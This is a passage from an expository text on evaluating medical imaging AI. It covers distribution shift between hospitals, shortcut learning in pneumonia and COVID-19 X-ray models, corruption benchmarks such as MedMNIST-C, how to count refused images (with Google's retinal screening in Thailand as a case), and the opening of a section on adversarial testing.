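The relation between findings and outcomes can also change even if definitions stay the same. If a better treatment arrives, an older risk score will overestimate deaths among patients with the same findings. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review that has not been peer reviewed, therefore treats shift as a change in the inputs or in the mechanisms that link data, clinical decisions and outcomes.

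In practice, several shifts usually happen at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and in about 1% of the others. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels differed too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

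### The same model at 20% and 2% prevalence

Prevalence shift is the easiest kind to calculate. Take the invented pneumonia model, with its sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and write π for the prevalence. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)).

The model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, both in an emergency department where 20% of patients have pneumonia and in a clinic where 2% do. In 1,000 X-rays from the emergency department, it flags 180 of the 200 patients with pneumonia and 80 of the 800 without it, so 69% of the 260 flagged patients are ill. In 1,000 X-rays from the clinic, it flags 18 of the 20 patients with pneumonia and 98 of the 980 without it, so only 16% of the 116 flagged patients are ill.

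Zech and colleagues' data include a real case close to this one. They set the threshold separately at each site so that the model detected at least 95% of pneumonias. A model trained at NIH had a similar specificity at Mount Sinai (21%) and in Indiana (18%). But 40% of the patients it flagged at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in Indiana.

The AUC does not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but calibration does. If only the prevalence has changed, from π₁ to π₂, the company can correct each score by converting it to odds and multiplying:

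new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)].

Suppose that a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, was well calibrated at 20% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the prior odds are 0.082 times what they were, so the score's odds fall to about 0.33 to 1 and the patient's chance of pneumonia is 25%. This correction fails if p(x given y) has also changed, as it often has. A clinic with few pneumonias may also see milder ones, and the model will then miss a larger share of them.

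### How to build a shift test

Testers have four main designs to choose from.

| Design | Inputs | Measure | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital hold-out | Labelled data from hospitals that supplied no training data | Gap in performance between new and training hospitals | Many things differ between hospitals, and the test usually includes few of them |
| Later years | Older data for training, recent data for testing | Change in accuracy and calibration over time | Covers only changes that have already happened |
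| Scanner or subgroup comparison | A test set that records each patient's scanner, age, sex and so on | Performance in each group, especially the worst | Small groups, and scanners that serve different kinds of patient |
| Counterfactual images | Existing test images and a generator that can change one attribute | Change in performance between original and altered images | The generated images may be wrong |

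Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, advise developers to split their data by both place and time, where feasible, before any clinical evaluation. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, tested a model developed on 9,860 patients on a more recent set of 5,893, comparing results across imaging settings, clinical factors and patient groups. A single hospital can test a model on later years of its own records. But if the hospital replaces its machines, updates their software and changes its referral rules in the same year, the test alone cannot separate the effects.

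Comparing scanners within one hospital often doesn't avoid this difficulty. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. Pneumonia was present in 41% of the ward X-rays and 33% of the emergency ones, so comparing the two makes there would also mean comparing two groups of patients. A tester can reduce the problem by matching, which means choosing patients so that both groups have the same ages and the same share of pneumonia.

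Subgroup comparisons are also limited to what someone recorded. In hidden stratification, a model does well overall but badly on an unlabeled subtype of a disease. Because the subtype has no label, the results don't list it separately.

A low score at a new hospital may simply mean that the cases there are harder, so testers also have to decide what to compare it with. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, therefore recommends keeping the test images fixed where possible and changing the training data. The tester compares the model with one trained with data from the new hospital, scoring both on that hospital's images.

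In Zech and colleagues' study, which of two models seemed more portable depended on the comparison. The NIH model's AUC fell by 0.055, from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai model's fell by 0.085, from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. But when both models were tested on the same images, the Mount Sinai model came closer to the local one. It did 0.033 worse than the NIH model at NIH, whereas the NIH model did 0.107 worse than the Mount Sinai model at Mount Sinai. These figures are rough, because the training sets differed in size and a local model may benefit from local quirks, but they suggest that much of the Mount Sinai model's apparent loss came from NIH's images being harder to classify.

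### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a model on pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. To find out why, they trained another network to identify the source of each X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so the source was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their X-rays showed, gave an AUC of 0.861.

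The source of an X-ray is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data but has no stable link to the disease. Some clues to the source were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

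Recognising the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model used that information, so Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each source and 5% pneumonia overall. Strengthening the association raised the AUC in internal testing but lowered it in Indiana. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

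Much of the pooled model's AUC of 0.931 came from telling the two training hospitals apart, so the fall to 0.815 at Indiana doesn't show that the model ranked patients worse there. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as those within either training hospital. Indiana's result is also imprecise (interval 0.745 to 0.885) because its X-rays included only 39 pneumonias.

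Many COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Researchers trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from NIH. It did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images, where both groups came from one region, also did much worse on outside data.

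DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler networks did no better. Concept shift was plausible, because X-rays printed in papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests that can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then looked for the specific shortcuts. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a model's output, often highlighted left and right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect. One pair of images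 is a small sample, but the swap is stronger evidence than a map because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites work in which some saliency methods barely responded to changes in the model they were meant to explain.

DeGrave and colleagues also found a limit to testing on held-out hospitals. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as at the hospitals they were trained on. If sicker patients everywhere are X-rayed from the front, a model can use beam direction as a shortcut and still pass an external test. Such a model would be of little help with a patient whose disease is not yet obvious to the staff.

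These models are now of historical interest, but later work suggests that the problem depends mainly on how researchers assemble their data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that look for particular shortcuts in a dataset. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. These results cover only sharpness and contrast, so they do not rule out other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular types of network, and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

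### Camelyon17

A widely used hospital hold-out test in pathology uses Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer at five hospitals. In the *WILDS* version, a model has to decide whether the centre of a small square of tissue contains tumour. Half of the squares do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. *WILDS* trained models on images from three hospitals, tuned them on a fourth and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-back squares from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. Earlier work on similar images suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how their laboratories stain tissue, which would make this largely an acquisition shift.

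Three training methods meant to produce more robust models did not beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital. One trains the network to represent images from different hospitals in similar ways (59.5% accuracy), another looks for features that predict tumour equally well at every hospital (64.2%), and the last concentrates on the training hospital with the worst results (68.4%). Repeated runs of the same method typically differed by 6 to 8 points, too much to tell which method was worst.

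The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the effect of changing hospitals. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the held-back squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares. The 93.2% therefore measures accuracy on slides the model has partly seen, and the 23-point gap combines the effects of a new slide and a new hospital. Testing on whole slides kept out of training would separate the two. The benchmark's developers also chose datasets because they showed large drops, and left out others with real shifts but small drops. Camelyon17 therefore shows that severe failure is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

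*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduces the result in a new run of the ordinary training method, with an accuracy of 96.6% at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others. The new run used the same type of network as the original, so it provides little evidence about newer types.

### Counterfactual images

Hold-out tests need labelled images from the new setting, which a company may not have for a rare disease or a recently released scanner. Testers often alter existing images instead, for example by changing the brightness or adding blur. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue that tests using such simple changes can overestimate robustness. Developers routinely apply the same kinds of change to training images, so a model may perform well on the altered images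 and still fail on images from a different scanner.

They instead generate an image of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on another machine. They trained a generative network on images labelled with attributes such as the make of scanner, but not with the diagnosis. Given an X-ray, the network computes a compressed description of what is specific to that image. The tester then changes the scanner label but not the description, and the network generates a new image from the two. If this works, the patient's anatomy stays the same and only the effect of the scanner changes.

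To check the method, Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia models on Spanish X-rays from one of two makes of scanner and tested them on real images from the other, matching the groups by age and by the share with pneumonia. They compared the real change in performance with the change each stress test had predicted. Performance fell when models moved from one make to the other and rose in the reverse direction. The generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every model. Across 18 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, against 0.30 for the best of five simple alterations.

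That correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. The 18 comparisons fall into two groups of nine, one for each direction, and a test that gets both directions right will have a high correlation even if it ranks the models poorly within each group. A rank-based measure of agreement was only 0.49, though still well above the best simple alteration's 0.13. In one direction, the generated images were off by 0.017 on average, less than half the error of any simple alteration, but in the other they did no better than blur (0.032 against 0.031).

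When the models graded breast density on mammograms, the simple alterations barely reduced their performance, but real images from three other scanners reduced it substantially. The generated images correctly predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop, especially for one older scanner. These results support the warning about simple alterations, but Stammel and colleagues tested each alteration at only one strength, and they acknowledge that the right strength probably varies between datasets and models. A stronger blur might have predicted more of the loss.

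The more serious restriction is that the generator was trained on images from the target scanners, so it could not have produced images for a scanner that nobody had used yet. It did not need diagnoses for those images, which saves a lot of labelling. The generator also relies on an assumed causal diagram, in which the make of scanner and the patient's sex affect the image independently. If one make of scanner serves the intensive care unit, the generator may learn to add signs of severe illness along with that scanner's style.

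### Can a sample of hospitals stand for all the others?

Every design in this section tests a limited number of settings, and critics can object that the next hospital may differ from all of them. A short calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that the pneumonia company tests its model at n hospitals, chosen at random from all those covered by the intended use, and that the model passes at every one. If it would fail at a share q of all hospitals, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

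q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Suppose a model is tested at randomly chosen hospitals and succeeds at all of them. Let q be the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail. After one hospital, q is 95%. After four it is 53%, and after ten it is 26%. Bringing it down to 5% would take 59 hospitals. Testing more patients at each hospital would make the result for that hospital more reliable, but it would not reduce q. The main Camelyon17 test set, for example, contains 85,054 squares of tissue, all from ten slides at a single hospital.

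Real samples are also rarely random. Hospitals that share data with researchers are likely to have better records, and perhaps newer equipment, than those that don't. Testing at three or four sites therefore falls well short of showing that a model works "across hospitals". In the 2026 rerun of Camelyon17, accuracy differed by 11 points between the two new hospitals, so an estimate based on only one of them would have depended on which was tested.

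But the objection applies mainly to passed tests. A single failure refutes a claim that a model works everywhere, and a failure with a known cause is useful to other hospitals too. If the company finds that its model fails on one make of portable machine, any hospital can check whether it owns that machine. There are far fewer makes of X-ray machine than hospitals, so testing by cause can cover much more of the intended use than testing by site. But it cannot cover causes that nobody has thought of. Zech and colleagues had to inspect the images by hand to learn that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

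When a hospital replaces its scanners, it becomes a new setting for the model, and an earlier pass may no longer apply. This is one reason to monitor performance after installation. A hospital that resembles none of the tested sites needs to test the model on its own patients, although a small hospital may see too few pneumonia cases for a precise result.

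## Testing with noisy, degraded and missing inputs

A model can receive unfamiliar inputs even in the hospital where its developers trained it. Patients move during an X-ray, staff misjudge the exposure, and archives compress files. A corruption test degrades inputs in controlled steps, for example by adding blur or noise, and measures how much performance drops. It needs no new patients, so it costs much less than collecting images from another hospital.

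### How a corruption test works

The tester starts by listing the degradations that staff and equipment produce. For the invented pneumonia model, these might include motion blur, underexposure, sensor noise and heavy file compression. She sets several levels of severity for each, ideally after checking how bad real images get. It helps to have radiologists read some of the degraded images too, because if blur also hides the pneumonia from them, a wrong answer is hardly a fault in the model.

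She then applies every degradation, at every level, to the same test set. The patients and the reference standard stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the degradation. Suppose the company blurs its 1,000 X-rays at five levels, runs both its own model and an older baseline model on them, and gets the following error rates.

| Blur level | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
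|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% | 24% | 35% | 100 |
| Baseline model | 18% | 19% | 21% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 130 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a widely used summary of such results. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) for the baseline's. The corruption error is

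CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ B(s, c), with both sums over the five severities.

For blur, the pneumonia model's corruption error is 100/130, or 0.77. Dividing by a baseline puts mild and destructive corruptions on a similar scale, so the tester can average the results across blur, noise and other corruptions.

A model can get a low corruption error just by being accurate on clean images, so the relative version subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every level. For the pneumonia model, the result is (100 − 50)/(130 − 90), or 1.25. The model makes fewer mistakes than the baseline on blurred X-rays, but blur reduces its accuracy more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a comparable pattern in everyday photographs. ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 77% relative to the older AlexNet, but this improvement came mostly from better accuracy on clean photographs.

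The error rate also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Without blur, the pneumonia model has 30 misses and 70 false alarms. Suppose that at level 3 it has 120 misses and 50 false alarms. The error rate rises by only seven points, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. For this reason, many medical tests use the balanced error, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is 1 minus the average of sensitivity and specificity. In this example, it rises from 10% to about 24%.

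The tester should also count flips, the patients whose result changes when the image is degraded. If blur at level 3 makes 110 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right in a test set of 1,000 patients, accuracy falls by 7 percentage points, but 15% of patients get a different result.

Finally, she checks whether the model's confidence falls with its accuracy. If it does, staff can double-check the uncertain results. A common measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, she groups the predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

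### MedMNIST-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions include snow, frost and fog, which are useless for testing an X-ray model. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a medical equivalent built from 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging. Every dataset has versions with file compression and pixelation, and the other corruptions depend on how clinicians make the images. Microscope images get air bubbles and stain deposits, ultrasound gets speckle noise, and skin photographs get the black corners left by a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) and text added by the camera. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

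Di Salvo and colleagues trained five common networks on the clean images and compared their balanced accuracy, averaged over all the datasets.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |

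A developer who chose VGG16 over ViT-B/16 for its clean score would gain 1.6 points on clean images and lose 6.1 points on corrupted ones. ResNet50 did worse than AlexNet, the opposite of the result on everyday photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest the amount of training data may matter, so robustness rankings from one field may not hold in another.

Scores on corrupted inputs do not predict accuracy in a clinic, because the benchmark weights every corruption and severity equally. The pneumonia model's average error over the five blur levels is 20%. If 80% of an emergency department's X-rays were sharp, 15% had blur at level 1, 4% at level 2 and 1% at level 3, the model's error there would be 10.3%. A company needs to know how often each degradation occurs to estimate the number of mistakes from a benchmark result.

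The most harmful type of degradation also varies with the type of image. The network in *MedMamba* (2024) was particularly sensitive to rotation in photographs of the ear. On images of blood cells, a change in colour temperature reduced accuracy the most, from 98.4% to 95.1%.

Developers can improve their scores by training on the corruptions used in the test. When Di Salvo and colleagues did this with a small network, its AUC on the corrupted images rose by 9.2 points on average. When they excluded the tested category of corruption from training, the gain was 4.0 points, so more than half of the original gain depended on training on that category. A general-purpose method gained almost as much, at 3.9 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly.

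### Marks on the image

Some artefacts do harm by adding a misleading clue. Doctors sometimes draw around a suspicious mole with surgical ink before photographing it, so a model trained on such photographs may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. *Medical AI Is Going Just Great*, an online collection of failures in medical image models, lists this problem as "Ink Mark Means Cancer". In radiology, DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detector responded to the left and right markers on chest X-rays.

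Adding random noise would not have exposed either fault. To find such a fault, the tester has to add or remove the suspected mark and leave everything else unchanged, for example by photographing the same mole before and after a doctor draws on the skin.

### Signals and patient records

Heart tracings and other physiological signals degrade in their own ways. An electrocardiogram picks up interference from the mains supply, drifts as the patient breathes and goes flat when an electrode comes loose. Testers can add each of these faults to clean recordings in steps, as with images. Researchers have done less of this work on signals than on images. Of the 526 combinations that Balendran and colleagues found in their review of robustness research, 41 involved physiological signals and 167 involved images.

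In patient records, a wrong unit can do more damage than noise. Laboratories report blood glucose in either millimoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and the second figure is about 18 times the first. A model that expects milligrams per decilitre will treat a healthy value of 5.5 millimoles per litre as dangerously low blood sugar. A range check will catch that error, as well as a temperature of 98.6 entered as Celsius, but it will miss a weight of 154 pounds entered as kilograms, because some patients do weigh 154 kilograms. Testers should therefore concentrate on unit errors that produce plausible values.

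Missing values are harder to simulate, because they are often missing for a reason. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician drops a sample tube. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as age. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing value itself or on something unrecorded, such as a doctor's suspicion.

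Suppose a sepsis model uses lactate, a blood test that doctors tend to order when they are worried. At the training hospital, doctors order it for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of these have sepsis. Of the 800 patients without a result, 16 have sepsis, or 2%. The model learns that a missing lactate result means low risk. At another hospital with similar patients, doctors order the test only for the 50 who look sickest, 30 of whom have sepsis. The other 46 sepsis cases are among the 950 patients without a result, so the risk in that group is nearly 5%, more than twice what the model learned.

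To reproduce this failure, a tester would have to delete the lactate results of the less sick patients, and then delete lactate entirely to represent a hospital that never measures it. Deleting values at random would instead show what happens when results get lost. Balendran and colleagues found one study that tested random gaps, non-random gaps and the loss of a whole feature. Another tested models on subsets of inputs chosen for their clinical usefulness, cost and ease of collection.

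Patient selection can also hide failures caused by missing inputs. Wong and colleagues left out patients who did not yet have a blood count, so their main results cannot show how Epic's second sepsis model performs without one.

### Repeat measurements

If a patient has two X-rays ten minutes apart, the disease has not changed and the model should give the same answer. Suppose a company tries this with 200 patients and the answer changes in 14 of them, or 7%. One answer in each of those 14 pairs must be wrong, so at least 14 of the 400 answers are wrong. The test therefore shows, without any reference standard, that the error rate is at least 3.5%. The actual rate could be much higher, because a model that clears every patient would be perfectly consistent while missing every case of disease.

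Many flips come from patients whose scores are close to the decision threshold, so the tester should also record how much the scores vary. If repeated scores from the same patient roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, about 95% of pairs will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × s. With s = 0.03, that is about 0.08. A patient who scores 0.52 on one image could easily score below a threshold of 0.5 on the next.

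Repeat X-rays expose patients to extra radiation, so researchers may prefer pairs already in the archive. But staff often repeat an X-ray because the first one was poor, and such pairs would make the model look less consistent than it is. Photographs of the skin or retina are easier to repeat.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip probability comes from a simulated version of this test. They turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and counted how often the network's answer changed from one frame to the next. This is cheaper than taking new images, but it leaves out changes in the patient's posture and breathing.

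### When a model refuses an input

A model need not give an answer for every input. If a cataract hides the retina, a photograph may contain no usable evidence about diabetic retinopathy, and the safest output is to decline to grade it and refer the patient for another photograph or an examination.

When a quality check refuses some inputs, the accuracy figures depend on how the refusals are counted. Suppose the pneumonia company adds a check that refuses 100 of its 1,000 X-rays, including 40 from patients with pneumonia. Among the 900 accepted X-rays, the model finds 240 of the 260 pneumonias and clears 590 of the 640 X-rays without pneumonia.

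| Treatment of the 100 refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 92.3% (240 of 260) | 92.2% (590 of 640) |
| Counted as flagged | 93.3% (280 of 300) | 84.3% (590 of 700) |
| Counted as cleared | 80.0% (240 of 300) | 92.9% (650 of 700) |

Leaving refusals out makes the same model look better than it did without the quality check, when both figures were 90%. The right way to count refusals depends on what happens to the patient. A refusal works like a flag if a radiologist reads all refused X-rays first, and like a clearance if they go to the back of the queue. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, a study of human graders, kept ungradable images in its accuracy figures because cataracts are common there and those patients need referral anyway. Whichever method a company chooses, it should also report the refusal rate and, if it can,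 how many of the refused patients were ill.

That number is often uncertain. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first retinal photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% again had ungradable photographs. The share with disease could therefore have been anywhere from 10% to 38%.

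Patients whose images are refused tend to differ from the rest, but they are not always much sicker. In a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* found that ungradable images had largely the same risk factors as the disease. But among 799 patients with ungradable images who then had a full eye examination, sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in the programme as a whole. These patients may not represent those who did not return for an examination.

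Specialists also disagree about which images are too poor to use. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a study from Kenya, one grader called 105 images ungradable, but two others both considered 30 of them good enough. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites earlier studies in which agreement between retinal specialists ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. There is therefore no firm reference standard for judging whether a model was right to refuse an image.

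Many refusals are avoidable. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0% of patients had at least one eye that a grader could not assess. After staff dilated the patients' pupils and retook the photographs, the figure fell to 11.4%. A refusal rate therefore depends on the camera, the staff and the procedure as well as the model.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

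Google's early field study of retinal screening shows how much trouble refusals can cause. Nurses in Thailand photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the images to specialists, whose results could take up to 10 weeks. Google's model detected signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using it in 11 clinics.

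Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set quality standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

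None of this shows that the model misread the photographs it accepted. Rejecting images may well have prevented wrong answers, but the clinics had no convenient way to deal with so many rejections. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, so a rejected image no longer led automatically to a referral.

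The system's accuracy figures published two years after the field study were more encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients recruited from nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who checked the same images had a lower sensitivity (84.8%) and almost the same specificity. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it cannot serve as a refusal rate. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. A comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), lists more objective decisions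 about ungradable images among the benefits that were "implied but unproven".

### Do simulated corruptions predict real failures?

A tester could have simulated the Thai clinics' poor light and hurried photography in advance. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examined how well such simulations work. Its program, ModelAuditor, uses a language model to ask about the intended clinic, choose suitable degradations from a list of 22, run them and write a report. An audit takes less than 10 minutes and costs less than 50 US cents.

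In one test, ModelAuditor audited a prize-level melanoma classifier for use in rural clinics with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. It also worked best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged, and its expected calibration error was 0.11. According to ModelAuditor's report, the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. That understates the miss rate, since a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half of melanomas, and even 0.59 means missing 41%. Users of automated audits should read the measurements as well as the summary.

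Kuhn and Buettner then ran the classifier on an independent set of skin photographs with off-centre lesions, uneven lighting, hair and clothing. The AUC fell by more than 15%, which they regard as confirmation of the audit. The drop confirms that the classifier was fragile, but because the new photographs differed in all these ways at once, it does not show how much each predicted weakness contributed.

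Their retraining experiments are more informative, because if simulated degradations closely resemble the real differences between hospitals, training on them should recover much of the lost performance. On Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images from five hospitals, the AUC fell by an average of 7% at a new hospital. Training on simulated differences in staining and tissue preparation recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy. Across three types of image, Kuhn and Buettner report recovering 15% to 25%, although they also write that ModelAuditor recovered "most" of the loss, which contradicts those figures. The simulations apparently captured some of the real differences but left most of the gap unexplained, though the networks may also have failed to learn all they could from the simulations. The choice of degradation also mattered. On skin images from an Australian clinic, models trained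 with a general-purpose set of alterations did worse than models trained with none.

The size of the performance drop in a simulated test can also be misleading. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested a network that classified tissue images with a balanced accuracy of 88.55%, but averaged only 24.89% on the MedMNIST-C corruptions. They used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and trained the network from scratch, so a clinical model might lose much less accuracy. They say that tests on independently collected images are still needed. In Stammel and colleagues' comparison of X-ray machines, blur and other simple alterations also predicted the real changes in performance poorly.

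A bad result in a corruption test is therefore more useful than a good one. If moderate blur halves the pneumonia model's sensitivity, and such blur occurs in practice, the company has found a fault it can fix or warn users about. A pass shows only that the model handles the degradations the company thought to test, at the levels it chose. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that even a large catalogue of simulated shifts cannot be exhaustive, and recommend continuous monitoring once a model is in use.

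## Testing with adversarial inputs

In an adversarial test, a program searches for the change to each image that most worsens the model's answer. The tester limits the size of the change, often so tightly that a radiologist could not see it. A corruption test instead applies the same kind of damage to every image, regardless of how much it affects the model.

### The worst allowed change

The test tries to measure the expected maximum loss:

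E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over every δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

As before, f is the model, x is a patient's image, y is the patient's true condition and ℓ is the loss. E is the average over patients drawn from the intended use. The new symbol δ is the change to the image, a list with one number to add to each pixel. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those numbers, ignoring signs, and ε is the limit the tester sets. A common limit is 4/255, which means each pixel of an ordinary greyscale image can get lighter or darker by at most 4 of its 255 steps.

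Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change usually does little harm. A very simple model might multiply each pixel of a 224 by 224 image by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are all the same size but differ in sign. If each of the 50,176 pixels shifts by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves about 224 times (the square root of 50,176) as far as one pixel alone could move it. If every pixel shifts by ε in the harmful direction, nothing cancels, and the score moves 50,176 times as far as one pixel could move it, or about 224 times as far as the noise typically does. Neural networks are more complicated, but Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that researchers generally trace adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave in this linear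 way.

The program cannot try every possible change. It finds the worst one it can, and a better search might find something worse.

### Who would alter an image, and why

Before running the search, the tester needs a threat model, a statement of who could alter the input, what they know about the model and what they would gain. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, while in a black-box test they have to work from the model's outputs or from a similar model.

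The attacker's aim affects which results matter. Suppose the search makes the hypothetical pneumonia model clear 180 of the 270 patients it had correctly flagged, and flag 90 of the 630 it had correctly cleared. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%, and specificity from 90% to 77%. An attacker who wanted to hide disease would find this model much easier to fool than one who wanted to fake it.

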